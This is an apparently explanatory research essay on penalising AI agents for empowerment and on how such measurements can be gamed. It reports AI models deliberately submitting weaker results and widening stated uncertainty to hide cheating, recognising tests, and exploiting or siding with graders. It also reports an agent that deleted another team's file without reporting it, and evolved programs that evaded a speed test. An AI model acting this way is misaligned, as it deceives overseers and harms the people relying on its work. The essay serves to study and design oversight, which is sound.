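High mutual information is hard to estimate even in very simple cases. For two correlated Gaussian quantities, Foresti and colleagues show that a small error in the measured correlation causes an error roughly $e^{2I}$ times as large in the estimated mutual information $I$. At 5 nats, that factor is about 22,000, so an error of 0.00001 in the correlation becomes an error of about 0.2 nats.

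Abdelaleem and colleagues are more optimistic about data with a simple underlying structure. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional observations that shared 4 bits through 10 hidden variables, and estimated almost exactly 4 bits from just 256 samples. On distorted images of handwritten digits, where the true value was about 3.3 bits, they obtained 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples. When the true value was 8 bits, the InfoNCE estimator with batches of 128 levelled off near 7, and the SMILE estimator gave large overestimates as the dataset grew. A version of SMILE with extra regularisation stayed accurate.

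One method for estimating capacity from limited data includes a check for failure, which most estimators lack. The user splits the data into smaller and smaller subsets and looks at how the estimate changes. If it changes roughly in a straight line, the user extends the line to an infinite sample. If it curves, the user reports that estimation has failed.

Abdelaleem and colleagues consider it crucial not to overestimate, and they regard modest underestimates as a minor concern because these shrink with more data. Those priorities are reasonable for scientists who want to avoid false discoveries, but for an empowerment penalty, underestimates are the more serious error.

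### Errors that the agent can choose

All of these studies used data from sources that had nothing to gain from a low estimate. Their average errors therefore reflect ordinary estimation error, and an agent rewarded for low estimates could cause much larger errors.

Even random errors become a problem if the agent can choose among them. Suppose a robot can adopt any of 1,000 configurations, each with a true capacity of 10 bits, and the overseer's estimates have independent errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. A typical estimate is about 10 bits, but the lowest of the thousand is about 8.4. With a million configurations, the lowest is about 7.6. The robot doesn't need to understand the estimator to benefit, because ordinary training that favours higher penalised reward would tend to select configurations with low estimates.

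The overseer can correct for this kind of luck by measuring the chosen configuration again with fresh data, which should give about 10 bits. Fresh data won't help if the configuration scores low for a systematic reason, such as effects that the critic can't decode or a code that the trials never include. The subsampling check can fail in the same way. If none of a million trials opens the vault, every subset gives an estimate of zero, so the line is straight and the check detects no problem.

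## Cases in which systems lowered a measurement of their own ability

The robots in the earlier examples lower their measured empowerment because doing so gives them more reward after the penalty. Apparently no one has published an experiment that tests whether real systems would do the same, by training an agent under an empowerment penalty and then checking whether it had degraded its own control. Song and colleagues, for instance, scored existing agents but trained none of them against the score.

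In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Li and Dennis trained agents under a penalty on a measure of power other than empowerment. They used several small environments and two variants of the cooking game Overcooked, and both of their training methods led to lower-power behaviour. Their measure, as *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (2024) explains, is how much an agent's expected return would fall if the other agents worked against it for a few steps. An agent can lower that number by depending less on its teammates, which has little to do with making its own actions unreliable.

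An extra experiment in Turner's thesis comes closer. He removed the absolute value from the AUP penalty, so that the agent's reward became

$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr).$$

Under this version, an action that makes the agent worse at the auxiliary goals earns it a bonus, so the agent had a reason to weaken itself if it could do so without losing much reward. With 20 random auxiliary goals and $\lambda=0.01$, it behaved the same as an ordinary AUP agent over the early part of each episode, the part that counted towards its score. That is mild evidence against self-degradation, but the experiment was about side effects, and with such a small $\lambda$ the bonus may have been too small to change the agent's behavior.

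### Digital organisms under a speed test

The closest known case involves evolution instead of training. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of experiments in which simulated evolution surprised the researchers. One is from Charles Ofria, who was studying digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete.

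Ofria wanted to know how organisms adapt to high mutation rates. They could become more robust to harmful mutations, but they could also evolve to perform certain tasks, which let them run their code faster and so copy themselves faster. To study robustness separately, he tried to block every mutation that increased the copying rate. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent, and otherwise left it in the population.

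Copying rates should then never have risen, but after staying constant for a while, they started to climb. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test measured a rate of zero for organisms that copied quickly everywhere else.

He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one, so organisms could no longer tell the two apart. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms had evolved to perform the accelerating tasks only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during the test, and therefore of surviving. In the normal environment, it still got the benefit of the task about half the time.

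A small calculation (not from the paper) shows why partial performance pays. Suppose an organism performs the task with probability $p$ on any occasion, and the system deletes it if it performs the task during its one test. It survives with probability $1-p$ and afterwards gets a fraction $p$ of the full speed-up, so the average gain per new mutant is proportional to

$$p(1-p).$$

This gain is zero for an organism that always performs the task, because it never survives, and for one that never performs it. It is highest at $p=\tfrac12$. More tests reduce the gain from behaving randomly but never eliminate it. With $k$ independent tests, the gain becomes $p(1-p)^k$, which is highest at $p=1/(k+1)$. With ten tests, organisms that perform the task about 9% of the time would gain the most, and their gain would be 86% lower than the highest gain possible with one test.

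The fix that finally worked tracked copying rates along each line of descent in real time and deleted any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. The organisms could not exploit differences between the test and normal life, because they were now tested during normal life.

The organisms were unaware of the test. Those that looked fast were deleted, and the survivors included some that were fast but didn't look it. Training could select for low empowerment estimates in the same way, as with the robot that had 1,000 configurations to choose from.

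The parallel with the one-switch robot is inexact. When the robot loosens its switch, even a perfect measurement of its capacity goes down. The organisms randomised their behaviour but kept the ability to do the tasks every time. Randomising got them past the test because it was short and pass-or-fail. If Ofria had averaged each organism's copying rate over hundreds of tests, an organism that did the task half the time would have measured as faster than its parent.

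Two other accounts in the collection involve systems that made themselves smaller or less active. In an experiment with simulated soft robots, the software saved time by simulating robots with fewer cells more coarsely. The robots evolved down to only a few cells, which made the simulation less accurate in a way that helped them move. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the software detected it, and the software then pushed them back out hard enough to propel the robots along. In the other, a system that evolved repairs for faulty programs had a limit on processor use, and it produced programs that slept forever. By the definitions used here, the sleeping programs complied, because a program that does nothing also has no influence.

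Lehman and colleagues chose 32 accounts from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts come from the researchers who did the work, so there is little reason to doubt that the events happened, but a collection like this can't show how often they happen.

### Deliberately weaker results from a language model

Evaluators of language models worry about *sandbagging*, in which a model underperforms on purpose during testing. Developers often decide what safeguards a model needs by measuring what it can do, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities could lead to fewer restrictions, much as a low empowerment estimate would lead to a smaller penalty.

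Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it tested in early 2026, describes a search for such cases. Anthropic took 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had another of its models rate each one for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. Researchers then read the 20 rated most suspicious.

Most of the 20 cases had other explanations. In four, the model had found a way to cheat but submitted a worse, honest answer instead. In another four, its instructions conflicted, and it kept to the original limits despite repeated automated prompts to try harder. In five, it submitted a good answer before announcing that it was refusing the task, so the refusal did not affect its result. The rating model seems to have misjudged one apparent failure because it was given only part of a long transcript.

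In one transcript, a model showed what Anthropic considers genuine sandbagging-related behaviour. The model had improperly obtained the answers to its test and could have submitted a nearly perfect result. It submitted a less accurate one, and wrote in its reasoning that a perfect result might look suspicious to a reviewer. The test was pass-or-fail and the weaker result still passed comfortably, so the lower accuracy did not change the outcome.

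Anthropic doesn't regard this as a central case of sandbagging, since the apparent motive was to hide cheating and not to seem less capable. It also notes that the model had read a comment in the test's code suggesting that the evaluators were interested in observing this kind of cheating, and treated the comment as a possible justification. Still, Anthropic found the behaviour concerning and hadn't seen it in similar tests of earlier Claude models.

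An earlier version of the same model similarly overstated its uncertainty. Anthropic had told it not to read certain records that contained the answer to its task. The model saw the answer by accident, through an overly broad search, and submitted it without disclosing this. It also deliberately widened the confidence interval around the answer so that its estimate wouldn't look implausibly precise. During this step, the model's internal activity included patterns that Anthropic associates with avoiding suspicion. Anthropic did not see this kind of cover-up in the final version.

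These two incidents show that a model can lower a score or a stated precision on purpose, but not how often this happens. The rating model could flag underperformance only when the text showed signs of it, so it might have missed some cases. A low score usually has an ordinary cause, such as a mistake by the model, a refusal to do part of the task, a poor prompt or too little time. Anthropic ran its biological tests on a version trained to be helpful without the usual safeguards because refusals had lowered the normal version's scores.

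### Acting rarely and recognising tests

Anthropic tested whether language models could use one of the tricks that Ofria's organisms evolved. It asked models to take a harmless action 1% of the time, such as using a particular variable name in code. A model that could do this reliably might behave well throughout a few hundred tests and then act badly a few times in millions of real uses.

At a 1% rate, the models should have taken the action about 40 times in the 4,000 trials per condition. When they had to find their own source of randomness, they never took it. Claude Mythos Preview typically reasoned that 1% is unlikely and so decided against the action every time. When Anthropic suggested a way to make random choices, Mythos Preview took the action 18 times and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, took it 22 times. These models were bad at deliberate randomness without help, even though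 blind selection had produced random behavior without any reasoning.

The organisms had earlier responded differently to a recognisable test. Anthropic used tools that interpret a model's internal activity to look for signs that Mythos Preview classified its situation as a test. These signs appeared in 7.6% of its turns during automated behavioural tests, usually without any mention in its text, but in only about 0.3% of turns during ordinary internal coding work. Anthropic notes that the tests favoured high-stakes situations, and that the real-world figure could be higher in such situations. When researchers suppressed these internal signals in an early version, its misbehaviour in the tests increased moderately. This suggests that classifying a situation as a test had some effect on the model's behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the model hid abilities.

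The table compares these cases with the robot in the title question.

| Case | Selection or intention | What looked lower | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that loosens its switch (hypothetical) | Either | Ability | Real noise in its control |
| Organisms that stopped copying under test | Selection | Ability | Concealment |
| Organisms that did tasks half the time | Selection | Ability | Random behaviour |
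| Model that submitted a weaker result | Apparently intention | Task score | Concealment |
| Model that widened its confidence interval | Apparently intention | Stated precision | Concealment |

The organisms that did tasks half the time are the closest match, because they lowered a measurement of their ability by becoming less predictable. Unlike the robot, none of these systems damaged its own means of control. The language-model cases also differ because Anthropic had no penalty that rewarded a lower score. The model seems to have inferred that a lower score would be safer.

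### How often models exploit a score

If models rarely exploited the scores they are trained or tested on, an empowerment penalty might be fairly safe in practice, whatever its theoretical flaws. Recently measured cheating rates vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

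Faisal explains that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. These cases involve raising a score or finishing a task, so they are evidence that agents are generally willing to exploit measurements, not that they lower their own abilities. They probably understate the problem somewhat. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor can miss cases.

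The rate also depends heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. If agents under an empowerment penalty could see each other's work and one found a way to lower its estimated empowerment, many others might copy it, although nobody has tested this.

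### Training that makes models follow the grader

A model might exploit a measurement by accident, as the organisms did, or because it has learned to pursue what the measurement rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for the second possibility. It calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

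A model's aim is hard to infer from its behaviour alone. A model that wants to help its user and one that wants a high grade act the same whenever the grader rewards helping the user. Similarly, under an empowerment penalty, an agent that aims to have less power and one that aims for a lower estimate of its power will look identical as long as the estimate is accurate.

Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred some feature $f$ and that another party, such as the users or the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. They then measured how often each copy produced $f$. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rates, the result is

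$$\Delta_f=\ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1}-\ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}.$$

A positive value means the model sided with the grader. Most of the features were minor points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, with no correct answer that could influence the model's choice. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please one party. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party for each model.

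They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish the job only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, $\Delta_f$ rose from about 0.7 to 4.2. On 14 coding evaluations, the average tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while choices between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

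Training can strengthen this tendency considerably. In a separate experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. The results cover only coding tasks and a few models, and the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The researchers also can't rule out that an unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader. But if a model like the late version of o3 believed that its grader subtracted points for measured empowerment, it would have a reason to look for ways to lower the measurement, including ways its developers would dislike.

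### Why the penalty is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that even a careful designer can almost never choose an empowerment penalty that leaves nothing to exploit if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones.

Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under the designer's true objective, and $J_2(\pi)$ its total under the *proxy*, the reward that the agent actually receives. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

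$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The theorem covers finite environments and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It implies that, over the set of all policies, the only unhackable pairs are those in which both rewards rank the policies the same way or one reward gives every policy the same value.

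The one-switch robot illustrates the theorem and its connection with noise. Suppose the robot first makes a permanent choice to leave its switch intact, loosen it to a 10% error rate, or disconnect it. With no task reward, the proxy is minus the capacity and the designer's objective is minus the control gap.

| What the robot does | Capacity (bits) | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch intact | 1 | 1 |
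| Loosens it | 0.531 | 0.8 |
| Disconnects it | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves it intact with probability 0.7, otherwise disconnects it | 0.7 on average | 0.7 on average |

Capacity and control rank the three simple options in the same order, so with only those options the penalty isn't hackable. The rankings differ once the random policy in the bottom row is included. The penalty is lower for loosening the switch (0.531) than for the random policy (0.7), but loosening the switch leaves the robot with more control. To avoid this, the penalty would have to be a linear function of the control gap, but capacity is a nonlinear function of it.

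The proof for policies that can pick a plan at random at the start uses the same idea. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither ranks all policies equally. They must share a best policy and a worst one, and mixing these two in different proportions gives a scale from worst to best. Under each reward, every other policy is as good as some point on this scale. If the two rewards put a policy at different points, a mixture between those points would be better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So the two points must be the same for every policy, which means the rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues need a longer argument for policies that choose afresh in each state.

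Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because the theorem applies to both sets. But with a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers just two policies, the optimal one for its learned reward and a reference policy, and proves that the learned reward is unhackable for that pair. For an empowerment penalty, a similar guarantee would mean that the trained agent was no worse than some trusted agent by the designer's standard, which may be all the designer needs.

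The theorem does not apply directly to effective empowerment, which depends on the agent's whole policy and so isn't a fixed reward for each state and action. But a deterministic agent can already reduce a penalty on effective empowerment to zero.

Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". It counts a tiny disagreement between two absurd policies as much as a catastrophe. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition should also distinguish reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true objective, and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. By that standard, a robot that slightly loosens its switch might not count as hacking the penalty, but one that jams nine lamp switches and keeps control of the substation probably would.

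Even if a reward is hackable, an agent may not find the flaw. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and co-workers trained agents on hand-built imperfect rewards in nine settings. The agents hacked the reward in five of them.

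## Penalty designs that remove the gain from self-degradation

A designer can change how the overseer calculates empowerment and how the penalty uses the result. Most of the changes below block only one kind of evasion, so a designer would need to combine several, and some interfere with each other. Apparently nobody has trained an agent under any of these designs, so the comparison rests on definitions and worked examples.

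### Changing the calculation

The simplest change is to compute capacity from a model of the environment instead of estimating mutual information from logs. An agent then gains nothing by acting predictably, because the calculation includes every available action. In Wilson and colleagues' maze, for example, an agent that likes cheese always visits the cue first. Its empowerment is therefore always zero when its preferences are taken into account (they call this *actual* empowerment), even though it could have walked straight into one of the arms. The drawback is that someone has to build the model, and the penalty can't cover actions that the model leaves out, such as typing the right code into the vault.

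The overseer can handle the secret coin by adding the agent's memory and keys to the model. It then computes the capacity separately for each possible value of the secret and averages the results, which gives the full 1 bit. This overstates the robot's control if the robot doesn't know how the coin landed, but for a penalty, overstating control is safer than understating it.

The penalty has to treat the agent's memory as part of the starting state, not as an outcome. Otherwise the agent's memory of its own actions would count as something it controls, and it could lower its penalty by forgetting them. But the overseer does need to count the memory of any other machine that takes the agent's orders, or the agent can hide its control by giving orders to be carried out later. For a software agent that writes notes to files and reads them back later, it's hard to say whether the files are its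 own memory or another machine's. The overseer also has to find out what the agent knows, which may be feasible for a stored encryption key but much less so for an unusually good weather forecast.

Closed-loop capacity gives the correct 1 bit for the door that opens with the key matching a random sign. It is never lower than the open-loop figure, so an agent can't gain by relying on feedback. Long plans require a lot of computation, and without a time limit the capacity may be impossible to compute. *Capacity of Finite State Channels with Feedback* (Grigorescu, Boche and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can compute the long-run capacity of every channel with memory and feedback. Such an algorithm could solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve in general. The result holds even for channels with two inputs,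 two outputs and two internal states, and for some channels no computable upper and lower bounds can both be tight. *Shannon Meets Turing* (2020) proves similar results for channels without feedback.

A closed-loop penalty is still possible under these theorems, because the capacity over any fixed number of steps is computable. But the theorems mean the overseer generally has to pick a horizon, and the agent can then keep its options just beyond that horizon, as the robot does when it waits down the corridor from the control room.

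If the penalty uses an upper bound on empowerment, such as the dual formula, the overseer's estimation errors increase the agent's penalty. The agent then has a reason to make its abilities easier to measure. With a known model, the bound can be extremely tight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues computed capacity in their random environments with a guaranteed error of at most a hundred-millionth of a nat.

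However, a tight bound falls with the true capacity when the robot loosens its switch, so it doesn't prevent the robot from lowering its penalty by adding actuator noise. The overseer could instead compute capacity as though the hardware worked perfectly. The one-switch robot would then have a capacity of 1 bit at any error rate, and only cutting the wire would reduce it to zero. This would penalize robots with truly bad hardware for control they don't have, and the overseer would have to distinguish a very loose switch from a disconnected one.

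### Changing what the penalty covers

If the penalty ignores small amounts of empowerment, a robot can keep giving a cart weak pushes without ever being penalized. Summing empowerment over steps prevents this, because the weak pushes then add up to a larger penalty than one reliable push. But summing also penalizes long tasks more than short ones and gives a robot more reason to build a helper and then stop acting, as in the alarm example.

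Another option is to penalise decreases in empowerment as well as increases, as two-sided AUP does for attainable values. If the robot loosens its switch and its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53, it is then penalised for the 0.47-bit drop instead of having its penalty reduced by that amount. It also has less reason to smash the vase. But designers often want a robot to give up power, and a robot that hands back a master key, going from 6 bits to 2, would be penalised for the 4-bit drop.

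This design also doesn't address control that was unreliable from the start. A robot that installs a new switch with a 30% error rate gets 40% control but raises its empowerment by only 0.12 bits, so it has an incentive to choose unreliable equipment.

Armstrong confirms in *Subagents and impact measures* that an agent can still use subagents to become stronger than such a penalty would allow. Counting whatever the agent builds as part of the agent would solve this if anyone could define it. His most extreme example, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, is a powerful robot built around the original robot, which is boxed up inside and is the only one the penalty applies to. The inner robot never says anything, and the outer robot has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise.

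An overseer could try to avoid the definition by listing every machine the agent has assembled and every program it has started, then computing what they could achieve together. That would cover the robot that searches for the alarm and the machines that copy themselves. It would also count many harmless tools and miss a person the agent had talked into helping.

None of these changes lets the penalty distinguish control over a desk lamp from control over an electrical substation. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem for an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a little toxic waste and another produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen, the system picks the toxic reaction. A heavier penalty would eventually make the system shut the plant down, but it would never make it switch to the reaction that produces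 oxygen.

Weighting outcomes by what is at stake helps a lot but doesn't remove the gain from self-degradation. If the designer multiplies the substation's bits by 10, the robot that kept its substation switch almost perfectly reliable lowers its success rate to two thirds. It still keeps a third of its control while incurring 8% of the full penalty, because the weights don't change the relationship between bits and control.

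Weighting control gaps instead of bits fixes this too. If $g_i$ is the agent's control gap over outcome $i$ and $w_i$ is how much that outcome matters, the penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_i w_i g_i.$$

For a single switch, the robot succeeds with probability $(1+g)/2$, so its payoff is $U(1+g)/2-\lambda w g$. This is linear in $g$, so partial noise is never the robot's best choice. It keeps full control if $U>2\lambda w$ and otherwise gains by giving up all control.

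The drawback is that the designer has to list and weigh the outcomes that matter, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues consider specifying such values an open problem. They also want the weights to allow for good side effects, so that a system that found a free way to capture carbon dioxide would use it.

| Route | Design that closes it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
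| Noise in the controls | Weighted control gaps, or capacity computed for perfect hardware | Random harm that nobody steers |
| Predictable behaviour | Capacity from a model | Actions missing from the model |
| Secret keys | Agent's memory in the starting state | Knowledge the overseer can't identify |
| Reacting to events | Closed-loop capacity | Plans longer than the horizon |
| Many weak actions | Sum over steps | Swapping constant control for slow control |
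| Estimates that are too low | Upper bound | Errors in the model |
| Damaging existing controls | Penalty on decreases | Equipment that was unreliable from the start |
| Building a helper | Counting built systems | Persuaded people and unlisted helpers |
| Giving up lamps to keep a substation | Weights for stakes | Outcomes without a weight |

A penalty on decreases in empowerment does not always stop an agent from welding its switch in the position that produces the outcome it wants. The penalty applies only once, and only to the bit or the control gap that the agent gives up, so the agent will still weld the switch if the outcome is worth more to it than the penalty takes away.

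### Penalising attainment instead of capacity

The weighted control gap is close to the attainment-based measure of power in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Heitzig and Potham designed that measure for the opposite purpose, to have AI systems increase people's power.

They start with a set of goals that a person might have. For each goal $g$, the capability $C_g$ is the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for every step it takes. The person's power is then

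$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}.$$

Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals immediately and with certainty has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. The exponent $\zeta$ determines how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham want a person to count as more powerful when choosing between two certain outcomes than when choosing between two coin tosses, and they prove that this and their other axioms require $\zeta > 1$.

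They recommend an exponent of 2, partly for symmetry. With that exponent, a person who can choose freely among $k$ outcomes scores $\log_2 k$, a person with one fixed outcome scores 0, and a person who gets one of the $k$ outcomes at random scores $-\log_2 k$.

Finally, the measure combines different people's scores, giving the least powerful the most weight, and then combines the results over time and possible futures. The AI system favours actions that raise the total but doesn't maximise it completely, because the measure probably misses some aspects of power.

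For the one-switch robot, the two goals are "on" and "off", and the robot reaches each with probability $1-e$. With an exponent of 2, its score is $1+2\log_2(1-e)$.

| Error rate $e$ | Capacity (bits) | Score, exponent 2 | Score, exponent 1 | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.696 | 0.848 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.278 | 0.356 | 0.678 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.119 | −0.029 | 0.485 | 0.4 |
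| 0.4 | 0.029 | −0.474 | 0.263 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

At an error rate of 0.4, the capacity is almost zero, but the score with exponent 2 is well below zero, so subtracting it from the robot's reward gives the robot a bonus. A robot that makes a perfect switch this unreliable gains 1.47 bits' worth of reward, compared with 0.97 under a capacity penalty. A completely random switch gives the biggest bonus, while a switch stuck in one position scores 0. If the switch controls a city's power, the robot therefore earns more by causing random blackouts than by leaving the power on. The exponent makes sense for people, who are usually worse off with an unpredictable switch than a fixed one, but it has the wrong effect in a penalty meant to limit an AI system.

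(These figures are for a single choice in which the starting position doesn't count as a goal. In Heitzig and Potham's full definition, every state belongs to some goal, so the score can't be negative.) Replacing negative scores with zero wouldn't help much, because the robot would escape the whole penalty at an error rate of 29%, with 41% of its control left.

An exponent of 1 works much better. Random and stuck switches both score zero, and $2^I-1$ equals the control gap, $1-2e$. The axioms exclude this value, but they were written to protect people, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' theorems allow it. The difference is larger with many goals. An agent with a 10% chance of reaching whichever of 1,024 goals it chooses scores 3.4 bits with exponent 2 and 6.7 with exponent 1. An agent that can reach 16 of the goals with certainty scores 4 bits with either exponent. The less reliable agent therefore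 incurs the larger penalty with exponent 1 but the smaller one with exponent 2.

When measuring an AI system's power, the overseer should also assume that the system pursues every goal as well as possible. Heitzig and Potham instead compute each capability from a model of how a person really behaves, mistakes included. In one of their examples, a person picks the right option from a menu more often than any other, but not always, so a menu that is too long reduces their power. With a fairly typical setting ($\beta=3$ in their formula) and an exponent of 2, power peaks at 2.4 bits with about 19 options and falls to −1.4 bits with 1,000. If the overseer modelled an AI system this way, the system could lower its score by adding options. A system that chose perfectly from 1,000 options would really have 10 bits, but it would score −1.4.

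The discount for delay is another loophole. With a discount factor of 0.9 and an exponent of 1, a robot could lower its score by 1.5 bits by taking ten steps longer to do everything, and it would still reach all its goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' version can drop the discount because it covers a fixed number of steps.

The formula for combining people's power would be wrong for a group of AI systems, because it gives almost no weight to the most powerful. With its inequality parameter set to 1, two systems with 1 bit each get almost the same total as one with 20 bits and one with none. To limit the group, a designer would need a total that depends mostly on the most powerful member.

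The most serious problem may be the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that misspecification and manipulation can distort it, for instance if the list divides some goals into many more variations than others. Suppose an agent can shut down any one of 1,024 servers. This counts as 10 bits if each server is a separate goal, but zero bits if the only goal on the list is "some server is down". A penalised agent with any say in the list would therefore have an incentive to favour broad goals for whatever it controlled. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also note that a robot rewarded for this kind of measure can game the choice of goals.

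Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to choose which goals to include. But then the useless switches count again, and the measure loses one of its main advantages over capacity.

### Penalising only part of the future

Even a measure that no agent could game might be useless if the penalty stopped the agent from doing its job. In environments where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, Lindner and colleagues expect an impact penalty either to stop the agent from acting at all or to be too weak to prevent harm. They add that this problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting the detailed effects of its actions. For example, moving a box might change next month's weather, and an agent that could predict the change would technically have some control over the weather. They also cite Armstrong and Levinstein, who found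 that the range of useful values for $\lambda$ can be very small.

The switches show how bad the trade-off can be. Suppose the robot's job is to turn on a lamp, from which it gains 1, and it would gain 10 from a substation. If the capacity penalty is large enough to limit the robot's control gap over the substation to 1%, the robot turns on the lamp only 50.05% of the time, barely more than chance.

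One reply is that the penalty doesn't have to cover the lamp, which is the idea behind the "sparse" constraint from the early online discussion. The robot then turns on the lamp every time, and the designer can make $\lambda$ for the substation as large as necessary.

Shah and colleagues' sensor matrix is one way to write this down for continuous systems. They use it to select what an agent tries to control, but a designer could use it to select what the agent should not control. They also add noise to the sensor reading to keep the capacity finite. If the overseer fixed the amount of that noise and included no other noise in the calculation, a robot couldn't lower the computed capacity by making its own motors less steady.

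Leaving a variable out of the penalty doesn't let the agent freely use it to control variables the penalty covers. Suppose a robot's job is to move a crate, and the penalty covers only the pressure in a nearby tank. If the robot could open the tank's valve by pushing the crate against it, the penalty would count that ability, because it includes every way the robot can affect the pressure within the horizon.

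The choice of variables makes a large difference even without an adversary. Wilson and colleagues had to build a simplified version of their maze because the standard software reports position, reward and context together, which gives 24 possible observations. Each action then leads to different observations from the start, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. They advise computing empowerment over only the relevant variables when using the standard maze. A penalty computed over all the variables would mostly penalize the agent for being able to move around.

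The reply works well when the designer can name the dangerous variables and the task doesn't involve them. It doesn't help with an agent whose job is to run the substation, because that job involves the dangerous variables.

### Measuring without penalising

The designer could also measure the agent's power but leave the result out of its reward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure for tracking how much power people keep when they use an AI system. They recommend using it as a monitor rather than a training signal because "rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement".

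The measure is their second bound, the one that allows goals to overlap. It needs only two averages from logs. $\bar P$ is how often a run satisfies the goal being pursued, and $\bar K$ is how many of the $N$ possible goals a run satisfies, intended or not. The bound is

$$\bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N}+(1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}.$$

An overseer could apply the same formula to an AI system by assigning it tasks at random. If there are 100 possible tasks, each run completes one task on average, and the system completes the assigned one half the time, then it has at least 2.3 bits of closed-loop capacity. A system could lower this number by failing on purpose, so the result is more trustworthy if the system has nothing to gain from failing.

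A high empowerment reading could prompt a person to look more closely. Lindner and colleagues suggest a similar use for impact penalties, where the designer responds to a large value by giving the agent feedback instead of lowering its reward.

However, keeping the reading out of the reward doesn't remove all the pressure to lower it. Ofria deleted digital organisms that looked fast at copying, though he never rewarded slow copying. A developer who discards models with high readings applies similar pressure, but to far fewer candidates. With the estimation errors from the earlier example, the lowest of just ten readings would be about 0.8 bits too low. A model might also infer that developers prefer low readings and act on that, as the late version of o3 did with its beliefs about its grader. The monitor is therefore most reliable when developers rarely use its readings to select models and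 the models haven't learned what the readings are for.
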